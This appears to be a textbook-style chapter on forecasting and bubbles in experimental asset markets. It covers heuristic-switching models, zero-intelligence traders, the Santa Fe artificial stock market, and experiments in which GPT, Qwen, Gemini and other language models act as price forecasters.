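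The number η measures memory. At η = 0 only the latest error counts, and at η = 1 old errors count as much as new ones. The number δ is the fraction of people who keep their rule regardless of its score. Anufriev and Hommes set β = 0.4, η = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, so only a tenth of people reconsider their rule each period.

Suppose the first four prices in a market are 60, 62, 64 and 66. Each rule starts with a share of 25% and a score of zero. Participants forecast two periods ahead, so the forecasts of the fourth price used only the first two prices. Suppose also that the adaptive rule's previous forecast was 60.

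| Rule | Forecast of 66 | Squared error | Share among those who reconsider | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 61.3 | 22.09 | less than 0.1% | 22.5% |
| Weak trend | 62.8 | 10.24 | 3.0% | 22.8% |
| Strong trend | 64.6 | 1.96 | 82.2% | 30.7% |
| Anchoring and adjustment | 63.5 | 6.25 | 14.8% | 24.0% |

The strong trend rule does best, although even its forecast is too low.

The four rules now give forecasts of 64.97, 66.80, 68.60 and 66.50 for period 6. Their average, weighted by the new shares, is 66.87, and the pricing equation gives a price of (66.87 + 3)/1.05 = 66.54 for period 5. With the old equal shares, the price would have been 66.40. Switching has raised the price by 0.14 guilders, which slightly favours the strong trend rule in the next comparison.

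Few people reconsider their rule in any one round, so the shares change slowly. Even if everyone who reconsidered chose the strong trend rule, its share would take 20 periods to rise from 25% to 90%. When Anufriev and Hommes applied the model to one of the large bubbles in the 2008 experiment, the share passed 90% after about 25 periods. Then forecasts reached the limit of 1000 and the price began to fall. People who extrapolate strongly are most wrong at such turning points, so the rule quickly lost followers to anchoring and adjustment. In groups where the price swings faded, adaptive forecasting eventually became the most common rule.

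Small early differences can therefore lead otherwise identical markets to different results. If the price is stable at the start, adaptive forecasts are accurate, and using them keeps it stable. If the price starts with a strong trend, extrapolation is accurate and prolongs the trend.

### How well the model fits

Anufriev and Hommes tested the model on 20 groups, 14 from the 2005 experiment and six from the 2008 one. They gave every rule a starting weight of 25%, and the model predicted each price from the actual prices before it. The table shows the average squared error for four typical groups.

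| Price pattern | Everyone forecasts 60 | Best of the four rules alone | Four rules, fixed equal shares | Four rules with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady convergence | 10.82 | 0.04 (adaptive) | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Lasting waves | 9.32 | 0.66 (anchoring) | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Fading waves | 300.99 | 66.26 (anchoring) | 67.66 | 41.34 |
| Large bubble | 138,314 | 2,909 (strong trend) | 7,460 | 2,931 |

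The first column of results shows the rational-expectations prediction without a bubble, which had the largest error in all 20 groups. That prediction is easy to improve on because it ignores past prices. Using the last price as the forecast also gave a smaller error in every group.

The best single rule is a harder benchmark. It differs from group to group, so nobody could have known in advance which one to use. The switching model had a smaller error than the best of its own four rules in 14 of the 20 groups. In the other six groups, one rule fitted well throughout, and the model lost accuracy by giving weight to the remaining three.

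The comparison with fixed shares is the most informative because both versions use the same four rules and differ only in the switching. Switching reduced the error in all 20 groups, and by more than half in the large bubble shown above, though the typical error there was still about 54 guilders.

### Choosing the rules after seeing the data

Anufriev and Hommes had already seen the data when they built the model, and a flexible enough model can fit almost anything. The four rules came from the forecasts of the 2005 participants, who make up 14 of the 20 groups. Anufriev and Hommes found the values of β, η and δ by trial and error while trying to reproduce the price patterns of three of those 14 groups over all 50 periods.

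Those long simulations also used different starting shares for each pattern. Nearly equal shares produced steady convergence. Lasting waves required 35% for each of the two trend rules, and fading waves required 66% for the strong one. Even then, the size and timing of the waves were difficult to match. The long simulations therefore show that the model can produce all three patterns, but not that it could have predicted which pattern each group would follow. The one-step predictions in the table are better evidence because all the groups began with equal shares.

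The six groups from 2008 provide a partly independent check, because the rules did not come from their forecasts. Switching beat the best single rule in only three of the six, compared with 11 of the 14 groups from 2005. Choosing rules from the 2005 data probably made the model look somewhat better than it is. But switching still beat fixed shares in all six groups.

Anufriev and Hommes also held back the final periods of each session and compared the model's predictions with those of a standard statistical model that uses the last two prices. For predictions one period ahead, the switching model with its original parameters had the smaller average error in 16 of the 20 groups. This is a weaker test for the 2005 groups, because the researchers had estimated the individual rules from the last 40 periods of that experiment, which include the periods held back here. Among the 2008 groups, the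 switching model had the smaller error in four of six.

When Anufriev and Hommes fitted the parameters to each group separately, the best values of β ranged from 0.07 to 10, the highest they allowed, and those of δ from 0 to 0.95. Yet the fit was usually only modestly better than with the original values. The model's success therefore doesn't depend on one particular choice of parameters, but for the same reason these experiments provide little evidence of how quickly people switch.

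The switching idea also explains the difference between producers and investors. Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse applied it to the positive and negative feedback markets of Heemeijer and colleagues. The adaptive rule came to dominate among producers and the trend-following rule among investors, which matches the prices in the two markets. But the researchers had again chosen rules that suited the experiment. This version had only two, an adaptive rule with a weight of 0.75 on the last price and a trend-following rule with a trend factor of 1.

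Anufriev, Hommes and Makarewicz (2019), in *Simple Forecasting Heuristics that Make us Smart*, accept this criticism. They write that the switching model does not explain where its rules and their coefficients come from, or which rules to use in a new market. They instead use a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on biological evolution. Each simulated forecaster has its own set of rules, which differ in two coefficients, the weight on the last price and the strength of trend-following. Rules that would have forecast well are more likely to survive. The algorithm also changes some rules at random, swaps coefficients between pairs, and keeps a new rule only if it would have forecast better than the old one.

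These simulated forecasters start without coefficients chosen to suit their market. Their prices still converged under negative feedback and oscillated under positive feedback, as in the experiments. The genetic algorithm predicted the next price as well as the switching model or better, depending on the experiment. But the researchers still had to choose the general form of the rule, and a version whose rules could not include a trend fitted the experiments substantially worse.

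## Programmed traders and the Santa Fe artificial stock market

Anufriev and colleagues designed their simulated forecasters to resemble people. Other researchers have built much simpler traders to find out how much of a market's behaviour comes from its trading rules and how much from its traders' intelligence. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed that an auction can work almost perfectly even when its traders choose prices at random. With a few extra assumptions, nearly random traders also produce bubbles. The traders in the Santa Fe artificial stock market learn, and the outcome there appeared to depend on how fast they revised their own rules.

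### Traders who bid at random

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes how the experiment grew out of a university course on program trading. Students first traded by hand in a double auction with six buyers and six sellers. Each seller could supply several units at private costs, such as $34 for the first and $46 for the second, and each buyer had private values for the units they could buy. Supply matched demand at a price between $82 and $86. Prices quickly settled close to this range. When the students wrote programs to trade for them, prices settled there too but varied more.

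The students also wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher, so Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asks a random price between the unit's cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random price between zero and the unit's value. The program has no memory and does not try to maximise profit. Its only restriction is that it never proposes a trade at a loss. When twelve copies traded with one another, prices varied even more but still came close to equilibrium.

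The market also had high allocative efficiency, which is the total gain from trades as a percentage of the largest possible total. If a buyer values a unit at $120 and it costs the seller $34, their trade creates a gain of $86, whatever price they agree on. The random traders achieved about 99%, practically the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in their software before they published the result in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). They concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

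A simple auction shows how rules can have this effect. Suppose a seller has one unit, one buyer values it at 100, and many others value it at 50. Each buyer bids at random between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. With so many low-value buyers, the best of their bids will be almost 50. The high-value buyer bids more than that about half the time and otherwise loses to someone who values the unit at 50. The winner's value therefore averages about 75 out of a possible 100, so efficiency is about 75%.

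This is the worst case. Efficiency would be 91% if the other buyers valued the unit at 90, because they would win 90% of the time but each mistake would waste only 10. It would also be 91% if they valued the unit at 10, since each mistake would waste 90 but they would win only 10% of the time. Giving priority to the highest bid makes costly mistakes rare, even though nobody is trying to avoid them. Sunder reports that letting sellers name prices as well raises the minimum to 81%, as long as traders can keep making offers. With only one round, the minimum would be 50%, because a random bid is often below a random ask even when both sides could gain from a trade.

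Economists disagree about how much the auction itself contributes to convergence. When Gode and Sunder let their programs trade at a loss, prices no longer converged. Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the ban on losses already makes the traders individually rational, because they never attempt a trade that would leave them worse off. Sunder considers the ban so weak that it is almost the same as a budget limit imposed by the market. But a real auction can only stop people from spending money they do not have. It can't stop them from paying more than a good is worth to them, because those values are private.

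The result also applies to goods that buyers cannot resell. The value of such a good to its buyer does not depend on what others would pay for it later, so the main cause of bubbles is missing.

### Nearly random traders and a bubble

In *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Duffy and Ünver (2003) put similar programs into the share market of Williams and colleagues, where human traders had produced bubbles. In the version they used, the share paid an average dividend of 12 cents in each of 15 periods and $1.80 at the end, so its fundamental value started at $3.60 and fell by 12 cents per period.

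The share's expected value is the same for everyone, so a strict ban on losses would force all trades to take place at exactly that value. Duffy and Ünver replaced the ban with a looser limit, under which traders cannot spend more cash than they have or sell shares they do not own. They also made each offer depend on the previous period's average price:

offer = 0.848 × last period's average price + 0.152 × random number

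The random number lies between zero and 4.08 times the current fundamental value, and the price before the first period is set to zero. Duffy and Ünver call their final assumption weak foresight. At each turn a program becomes a buyer or a seller at random, and its chance of being a buyer falls from 48% in the first period to 25% in the last.

The formula makes prices rise and then fall, as in a bubble. In the first period the random number averages $7.35, so the average offer is 0.152 × 7.35 = $1.12. The average offer rises to $2.03 in the second period because last period's price is no longer zero. If the market price always equalled the average offer, it would pass the fundamental value in period 4 and peak at $4.81 in period 11, when the share is worth $2.40. It would then fall, because the range of random numbers shrinks along with the fundamental value. In the actual simulations, the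 growing surplus of sellers kept the price lower, and it exceeded the fundamental value by at most about $1.30.

None of these traders buys in order to resell at a higher price, so this kind of bubble can form without speculation. It does depend on the wide range of random numbers. If the upper limit were twice the fundamental value instead of 4.08 times, the average of the random numbers would equal the fundamental value, and the price would move towards it. Duffy and Ünver chose 4.08 and the other parameters to match the prices and trading volumes of the human markets. Their model explains why a price that starts low might rise slowly and then fall, but not why people are willing to pay more than the share is worth.

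They then applied the model, with the same parameters, to other experiments. In a market with a constant fundamental value, 95 of 100 simulations produced a bubble, compared with four of eight human markets. For a market without a fixed end, the model predicted that the price would rise to about twice fundamental value and never crash. In the open-ended markets of Duffy, Jiang and Xie, however, people priced the share below fundamental value. The model therefore works best for the experiment its parameters came from. It also cannot explain why bubbles often shrink as people gain experience, because its traders never learn.

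### The Santa Fe market

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute began building an artificial stock market with learning traders in 1989. In *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996) used this market to test whether traders with different beliefs would learn to have rational expectations. They argued that such traders cannot work out the right forecast by reasoning alone, because each would need to know what the others expect, which depends on what the others think everyone else expects, and so on without end. Traders can only try out forecasting rules and keep those that work.

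The market has 25 traders, who divide their money between a share and a safe asset that pays a fixed interest rate. The share's dividend varies around a long-run average. In each period it keeps 95% of its last gap from that average, and a random shock is added. Each trader forecasts the sum of the next price and dividend, and then decides how many shares to hold:

shares wanted = [forecast − price × (1 + interest rate)] / (risk aversion × variance of forecast errors)

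The numerator is the expected gain from holding a share instead of the safe asset. The denominator makes traders more cautious if their forecasts have been unreliable. The computer then sets the price at which the traders together want exactly 25 shares.

Each trader has 100 forecasting rules, each with a condition and a forecast. For example, a rule might apply only if the price is above its average over the last five periods and no more than 1.125 times the dividend divided by the interest rate. Its forecast might be 0.96 × (price + dividend), which is 86.4 if the price is 80 and the dividend is 10.

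The conditions draw on twelve true-or-false statements about the market, and a rule can require each one to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. Six compare the price with the dividend, which indicates whether the share is cheap or expensive. Four compare the price with its averages over the last 5, 10, 100 and 500 periods. Traders who use these four are doing technical trading, which means forecasting from patterns in past prices. The last two never change, so they are useless for forecasting and serve as a control.

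A trader could find the rule that gives the rational-expectations forecast. If everyone uses it, price plus dividend, like the dividend alone, keeps on average 95% of its gap from its mean from one period to the next, so the best forecast is 0.95 × (price + dividend) plus a constant. The same formula is best in every state of the market, so the rule needs no conditions.

Traders learn in two ways. After each period, they update their accuracy estimate for every rule whose condition was met, using an average of squared errors that gives more weight to recent errors. They base their next forecast on the most accurate rules that apply. Less often, a genetic algorithm replaces a trader's worst rules. *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined* (Ehrentreich, 2002) describes a version that replaces 20 at a time. The algorithm makes new rules by randomly changing a good rule (mutation) or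 combining two good ones, as in the simulations of Anufriev and colleagues. A bad new rule does little harm, because traders use it only if it proves accurate.

### Slow and fast learning

Arthur and colleagues compared markets in which the genetic algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average with markets in which it ran every 250. They simulated each kind of market 25 times, for 250,000 periods each time. The two kinds also differed in how quickly traders updated their estimates of their rules' accuracy and how often they combined rules, but Arthur and colleagues report that changing only the frequency of the genetic algorithm gave essentially the same results.

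When traders revised their rules slowly, the price soon converged to the rational-expectations value, adjusted for risk. Trading volume stayed low, and conditions based on past prices became rare. When traders revised their rules faster, these conditions spread until about period 150,000 and then remained common. Traders exchanged about three times as many shares, and periods of heavy trading and large price changes tended to cluster, as in real markets. Temporary bubbles and crashes also appeared.

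Arthur and colleagues attribute the difference to two competing effects. When most traders forecast rationally, the price stays near its rational value, and traders with different forecasts turn out to be wrong. But if several traders happen to acquire rules that predict further rises after a rise, their purchases push the price up and make those rules accurate. When traders revise their rules slowly, they discard such rules before many of them exist at once, but with faster revision new ones appear often enough to reinforce one another.

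These bubbles were much smaller than those in the laboratory. The price looked almost the same under fast and slow revision, and the bubbles became visible only when Arthur and colleagues plotted the difference between the two price series. The standard deviation of returns was practically identical, at 2.1007 and 2.1002. Faster revision changed how the agents traded far more than it changed the price.

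### A flaw in the mutations

Ehrentreich found that mutation itself added conditions to the rules. When a part of a rule that ignored some fact mutated, it became a condition with probability 2/3, while an existing condition remained a condition with probability only 1/3. If 10 of every 100 parts are conditions and all 100 mutate, about 3 of the 10 remain conditions and 60 of the other 90 become conditions, for a total of about 63. Repeated mutation alone would bring the share of conditions to one half. Other features of the program, such as a small penalty for each condition, kept the actual share far lower.

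The genetic algorithm ran four times as often in the fast markets, so mutation had more chances to add conditions. The larger number of technical conditions in those markets therefore did not prove that technical trading was useful.

Ehrentreich changed the mutations to leave the number of conditions unchanged on average, and removed contradictory conditions. In this version, traders eventually stopped using conditions altogether, however often they revised their rules. But they could still learn to use them. When Ehrentreich gave the share a dividend that rose and fell in a regular pattern, the traders used conditions and predicted prices better.

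Learning speed still affected the market, but only at much higher speeds. The table compares the corrected version with the Santa Fe researchers' published figures for the original. Excess kurtosis measures how often extreme price surprises occur, and is zero for a normal bell curve.

| Average periods between revisions | Excess kurtosis, original | Excess kurtosis, corrected | Trading volume, original | Trading volume, corrected |
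|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.072 | 0.004 | 0.355 | 0.244 |
| 250 | 0.320 | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.271 |
| 20 | not given | 0.050 | not given | 0.876 |
| 1 | not given | 9.046 | not given | 1.359 |

In the corrected version, revising rules every 250 periods gave almost the same results as revising them every 1,000. Extreme price surprises became common only when traders revised their rules every period. Technical trading probably did not cause them, since technical conditions had disappeared no matter how often traders revised their rules.

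The correction also weakens Joshi, Parker and Bedau's argument in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*. They used the Santa Fe market to show that each trader earns more by using technical rules, whatever the others do, but that all would earn more if nobody used them. In Ehrentreich's version, traders with access to technical rules had only a slight advantage, and only at the beginning.

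The complete disappearance of conditions may be partly an accident of the new design. The corrected mutations add conditions in proportion to those a trader already has, so a trader who loses the last one by chance can never get any back. LeBaron, one of the designers of the Santa Fe market, discussed this problem in a 2009 review of a later book by Ehrentreich. He accepted that the original result depended on the type of mutation, but he also pointed to tests in the book which suggest that conditions often disappeared through random drift and not because they were useless. Technical rules even seemed to have smaller forecast errors than other rules. Prices are so noisy that good and bad rules perform similarly, which makes selection between them weak.

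### Trading strategies as species

The same noise can keep a market away from equilibrium when traders' wealth changes but their strategies stay fixed. In *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020) treat each strategy as a species and the money invested in it as its population. Their simulated market contains a share, a bond and three strategies. Value investors estimate what the share is worth from its dividends and buy when the price is below that estimate. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders also estimate the share's value, but multiply their estimate by a random factor that can stay too high or too low for years.

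Trend followers can make money here because dividend changes partly persist from one day to the next, and the value investors ignore this persistence. The opportunity shrinks as trend followers hold more of the wealth. When they held about 40% of it, their trades had removed the predictable pattern from returns.

Scholl and colleagues first held each strategy's wealth fixed and measured its average return under many divisions of wealth. Value investors and trend followers both earned less as their own share of wealth grew. All three strategies earned the same return, about 2.05% a year, when noise traders held roughly 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. This was hardly more than the 2% return from buying and holding the stock, so the market was close to efficient.

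They then measured how a small increase in one strategy's wealth would affect the others' returns. Near the equal-return point, each strategy's returns rose when either of the others gained wealth. But when value investors held 55% of the wealth, their returns fell as trend followers gained wealth, while trend followers' returns rose as value investors gained wealth. Ecologists would call this a predator-prey relationship, with the trend followers as predators.

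When strategies could reinvest their profits, wealth shares moved towards the equal-return point on average, but in individual simulations they were often still more than 20% away from it after 200 simulated years. This is because luck hides small differences in skill. Investors often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation. It takes about (2/D)² years to establish, with a confidence of two standard deviations, that one strategy's annual ratio is higher than another's by a difference D. For a difference of 0.1, a 20% improvement on the US stock market's ratio of about 0.5, this is 400 years. Bad speculators could therefore lose their money, as Friedman argued, but too slowly to matter much within an investor's lifetime.

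These shifts in wealth affected prices. In one 200-year simulation, the three wealth shares explained 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing, the gap between price and fundamental value. Both were higher when trend followers had more wealth and lower when value investors had more. The most volatile periods came when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich. These sudden losses may partly reflect the model's design, since Scholl and colleagues let value investors take positions of up to eight times their wealth but did not let trend followers borrow.

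Other kinds of technical trading can have the opposite effect. Jackson and Ladley (2016) simulated a market with a wider range of rules and found that technical traders sometimes reduced volatility and made prices more efficient. The most helpful were contrarians, who bet against recent price movements. Researchers would need to know who traded with whom to find out which effect dominates in a real market. Scholl and colleagues note that few researchers can get such data, although regulators potentially could.

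## Language models in the price-forecasting experiment

The simulated forecasters of Anufriev and colleagues could only use rules whose form the researchers had fixed. A language model can calculate the fundamental value, repeat the last price or fit a curve to past prices, and it can switch methods between periods. Most market simulations remove this freedom by fixing each agent's strategy at the start, as Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out. Cars Hommes and his co-authors didn't fix the strategies of the language models in their markets. In the share market, some models kept the price at exactly 60 and others drove it up to almost 1000.

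### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with producers and investors

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues started with the producers' and investors' markets of Heemeijer and colleagues. In March and April 2024 they ran markets with six copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or six copies of GPT-4, for 50 periods each. The instructions described in words how forecasts affect the price, and every agent could see all past prices and its own past forecasts.

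The researchers varied temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and memory. Memory is the number of its own previous answers, including the reasoning, that an agent can reread before making its next forecast.

With a memory of three answers and a temperature of 1, both models reacted to the type of market much as people do. In the producers' market, people usually reached the equilibrium price within ten periods, while GPT-4 took 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 about 25. In the investors' market, the price soon settled slightly above 60 with GPT-4, while GPT-3.5 produced large price swings that were slower than those of human groups and did not die out.

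To compare the forecasts themselves, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted this rule to each agent and each human participant:

forecast = a × last price + b × own last forecast + (1 − a − b) × 60 + g × last price change

A forecaster whose a, b and g are all zero is a fundamentalist, and a positive g means trend-following. In the investors' market, g averaged 0.67 among people. The estimates for GPT-4 were close to that, and those for GPT-3.5 were higher. In the producers' market, g was near zero for people and for both models. The models therefore extrapolated trends mainly where other forecasters could make the trend continue. If everyone starts from the last price and adds 0.67 times the latest change, price swings die out, because they grow only when g is above 1.05.

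Copies of one model also made more similar forecasts than people did. In the investors' market, some people started from the last price and others started partly from their own last forecast, but the language models did not split into these two groups.

The estimates for the producers' market are harder to interpret. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write in one place that all the agents in this market expected the last price to continue, and in another that the agents did so less than people did. If all six agents had repeated the last price from the start, a price 20 away from equilibrium would still have been about 6 away after 25 periods. Prices settled much faster with GPT-4, so it must have used a better method early on. The estimates leave out this early learning phase.

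Memory affected convergence more than temperature did. The price converged in both markets when GPT-4 agents could reread their last three or five answers, but in neither when they could reread only the latest one, even though they still saw the complete price history. An agent may need a record of its earlier reasoning to notice that a method keeps failing.

In one of GPT-3.5's bubbles, the agents had been predicting further rises for many periods when, in period 39, one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5 while writing that it expected the price "to rise further". This stopped the rise, and a few periods later the agents were following the price down. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the low forecast to the randomness that comes with a high sampling temperature. The episode shows that an agent's written explanation may not be the reason for its forecast, which is a problem for studies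 that use such explanations as evidence.

Other early experiments suggested that language models would make markets calmer. According to Saxena and colleagues, *AI expectations and market stability* (Muntoni, 2025) found that older models produced bubbles less readily than people, although their forecasts were not fully rational. *Large language models as simulated human investors* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2025) found that more recent reasoning models behaved as fundamentalists. Results from auction markets seemed consistent with this, since language models that traded with one another in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) priced the asset near fundamental value.

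### Fifteen models in the market with large bubbles

Saxena and colleagues suspected that these results reflected the small variety of models in each experiment. They tested 15 models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Ai2, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. They also chose a less stable market, the 2008 market with forecasts two periods ahead. Each market had six agents and lasted 50 periods. As in the original experiment, agents learned of the upper limit of 1000 on forecasts only if they tried to exceed it.

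The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. They also classified all 188 single-model runs in 18 other ways, including a version of Kopányi-Peuker and Weber's test based on the average price. Every pair of methods agreed closely, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

They then compared the agents with rational expectations. For each bubble, they tested whether the excess of the price over 60 grew significantly faster than the 5% interest rate, which a rational bubble cannot do. For each agent, they tested whether its forecasts were biased. If forecasts are unbiased, a line fitted to predict the actual price from the forecast has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. An agent whose forecasts are always 10% too low fails this test, because raising them all by the same proportion would make them accurate.

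| Result in single-model markets | Models | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Biased agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a bubble | o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B, o3 | 100% | 145 to 430 | 22% to 95% |
| Sometimes a bubble | Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 | 40% |
| No bubble, but biased forecasts | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1, OLMO-Instruct, Qwen2.5, R1-Qwen, R1-Llama, Gemma | 0% | 58 to 76 | 79% to 100% |
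| Price at or very near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 to 61 | 0% to 25% |
| People in 2008 | – | 83% | 204 | 69% |

Only three of the 15 models matched the rational-expectations prediction that the price would equal fundamental value. Checking only for bubbles would reveal no problem with the seven models in the third row, but nearly all their agents made errors they could have corrected.

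Most of the bubbles grew too fast to be rational. The growth test showed this in all runs of o3-mini, 95% of Qwen3-14B's and 71% of OLMO-Think's, but in only one of six runs of o3. Saxena and colleagues conclude that o3's bubbles were mostly not speculative. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the test may have had too few periods to detect the growth. On average, o3's highest price was about 810, and its first bubble took about eight periods to peak. In a rational bubble, the excess over fundamental value would grow by 5% a period, or by only about half in eight periods. The bubble would therefore have had to start at a price of about 560, but the instructions said the first prices would probably be below 100.

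Qwen3-14B resembled people most, with similar average prices, peaks and proportions of biased agents. But its bubbles rose faster and deflated more slowly. Human bubbles took almost 16 periods to peak and about three more to lose half their height, while Qwen3-14B's took fewer than seven to peak and almost nine to halve. Neither pattern fits a rational bubble, which would collapse to 60 as soon as everyone learned of the limit.

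Changing the temperature or memory settings made little difference to Qwen3-14B, which produced a bubble in 56 of 58 runs, even when its agents could not reread any of their earlier answers. The commercial OpenAI and Gemini models were run only six times each. A model that produces bubbles in a third of its runs would show none in six runs about 9% of the time, so GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o Mini might occasionally produce one. Gemini 3 Flash is much less likely to, because it forecast exactly 60 every time.

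### Why models of middling capability produced bubbles

Saxena and colleagues think a model needs two features to produce a bubble. It must be capable enough to extrapolate in a sophisticated way, but not so capable that it works out the fundamental value and bases its forecasts on it. It must also sometimes forecast prices far above the latest one.

They measured capability as each model's average score on three tests of mathematics, science and programming. To measure willingness, they showed every model the same six prices (53.65, 55.18, 57.52, 60.47, 63.49 and 67.47) and asked it to forecast the eighth without knowing the seventh, as in the experiment.

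The answer depends on the method, and so does the price that follows if all six agents use that method:

| Method | Forecast for period 8 | Resulting price in period 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend divided by interest rate | 60.00 | 60.00 |
| Repeat the last price | 67.47 | 67.11 |
| Continue the last change in a straight line | 75.43 | 74.70 |
| Let the changes keep growing as before | 77.27 | 76.45 |

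The last price change was 3.98. If every agent extrapolates it in a straight line, the next change is 7.23, nearly twice as large. An agent that looks for a curve in the new data will find one, and if the other agents do the same, the price will soon follow that curve.

Models with low capability and cautious forecasts did not produce bubbles. The most capable models generally forecast 60, even if they extrapolated boldly in the six-price test. The bubbles came from models in between. This pattern is suggestive, but the experiment covered only 15 models, and the researchers found the pattern after they knew which ones produced bubbles.

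The agents' explanations are consistent with this. Saxena and colleagues used the Gemma model to classify them, after checking that it mostly agreed with human readers. In runs with bubbles, many agents described non-linear methods, such as extrapolating percentage growth, and few mentioned a fundamental value. GPT-4.1 gave similar explanations, but it made more cautious forecasts than they implied, and its markets only fluctuated around 60.

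An experiment with Qwen3-14B provides stronger evidence because it changed one thing at a time. Users can switch off this model's reasoning, the text it generates for itself before answering, without changing the model. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. Reasoning therefore made this market less stable, but it did not make the agents less rational, since 75% of them were biased with reasoning and 90% without it.

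The researchers then left reasoning off and asked the agents to pay attention to "second and higher order trends", for example by fitting quadratic or exponential curves. Bubbles appeared in 52% of 40 runs. Curve-fitting can therefore explain part of the effect of reasoning. But the new instructions also told the agents to take their time and think step by step, which may also have had an effect.

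### Six different models in one market

When six copies of the same model forecast together, every model except Qwen3-32B produced a bubble either in every run or in none. Only Gemini 3 Flash's copies all gave the same forecasts, but for the other models with consistent outcomes, the differences among copies were too small to change the result from one run to the next.

Saxena and colleagues then built a mixed market from six models whose behaviour alone was predictable. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think always produced bubbles, R1-Llama and Gemma never did but made biased forecasts, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini stayed at or near 60. They ran this market 50 times:

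| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with large price swings only in the first 25 periods | 30% |
| Bubble, with large price swings only in the last 25 periods | 12% |
| Bubble, with large price swings in both halves | 10% |
| No bubble, but noticeable price swings | 18% |
| No bubble and an almost steady price | 30% |

A bubble formed in 52% of the runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles by themselves. In about one run in eight, the price was fairly stable for 25 periods before large swings began.

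Two trend-followers in a group of six should find it hard to start a bubble alone. Suppose trend-followers extend the latest price change in a straight line, by adding it twice to the last price, while the other agents always forecast 60. The average trend factor is then twice the share of trend-followers, and waves grow only if it exceeds 1.05, which requires at least four trend-followers. With only two, each would have to add the latest change more than three times for waves to grow.

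The other models must therefore have contributed to the price rises. Saxena and colleagues similarly note that the price peaked well above 655, about the highest it could have reached if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had forecast 60 throughout. The error the models shared made up 41% of the total error, well above the one-sixth expected from six independent forecasters.

When a market is near the point where waves start to grow, small differences in the first few forecasts can determine whether enough agents join. This may be why identical markets ended so differently. The randomness of the models' answers is probably not the main reason, because bubbles still appeared in 55% of runs at a temperature of 0.3, but bubbles that started late appeared only at a temperature of 1.

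The 52% applies only to this combination of models. The researchers tried no other market of six different models, and replacing one model could easily make bubbles rare or certain.

### One stronger model among five trend-followers

Saxena and colleagues tested how a model adapts by putting five Qwen3-14B agents in a market with one agent running either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini. Every run produced a bubble. This fits the example above, in which five trend-followers can start a bubble regardless of what the sixth agent does.

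Both newcomers began by forecasting fundamental value but later abandoned that approach. GPT-5 Mini first combined fundamental value with the trend, then relied on extrapolation alone. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to estimate the other agents' forecasts and based its own forecast on those estimates.

| Sixth agent | Its points per period | Points per Qwen3-14B agent | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
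|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash earned 38% more than the other agents in its markets, and the bubbles there rose and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini helped to steady its markets by slowing the bubbles down, but it earned less than the other agents.

Each agent was right to join the trend, because an agent that alone forecasts the fundamental value earns nothing when the others expect a much higher price. If five Qwen3-14B agents keep forecasting 300 and the sixth forecasts the fundamental value of 60, the price is about 250. The sixth agent's best forecast is 286.4, because the price is then also 286.4 and the agent earns the full 1300 points. That forecast raises the price by 36 guilders, further above fundamental value.

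The best forecast in this example lies between fundamental value and the other forecasters' prediction, but much closer to their prediction. Finding it requires estimating what they will do, as Gemini 3 Flash tried to do. GPT-5 Mini changed gradually from one method to the other, so its forecasts lagged behind a fast-moving price.

Saxena and colleagues compare this behaviour to the heuristic-switching model, in which agents pick a forecasting rule from a list. Gemini 3 Flash did more than pick a rule, but it was still far from rational expectations. A fully rational sixth agent would have predicted the other five correctly and earned nearly 1300 points per period, more than twice what Gemini 3 Flash earned.

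In a market made up only of its own copies, Gemini 3 Flash forecast the fundamental value of 60. That forecast was correct because all the other copies gave it too, so this does not show that the model would keep forecasting fundamental value in a market where others did not.

### Models that recognise the experiment

A language model's training data may include descriptions of the 2008 experiment. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the pricing equation, which was not in the instructions. Its success against Qwen3-14B, which showed no sign of recognizing the experiment, may therefore come partly from better information rather than better reasoning. But recognizing the experiment was not enough to ensure success, since GPT-5 Mini could also identify the study when asked and still earned less than its neighbours.

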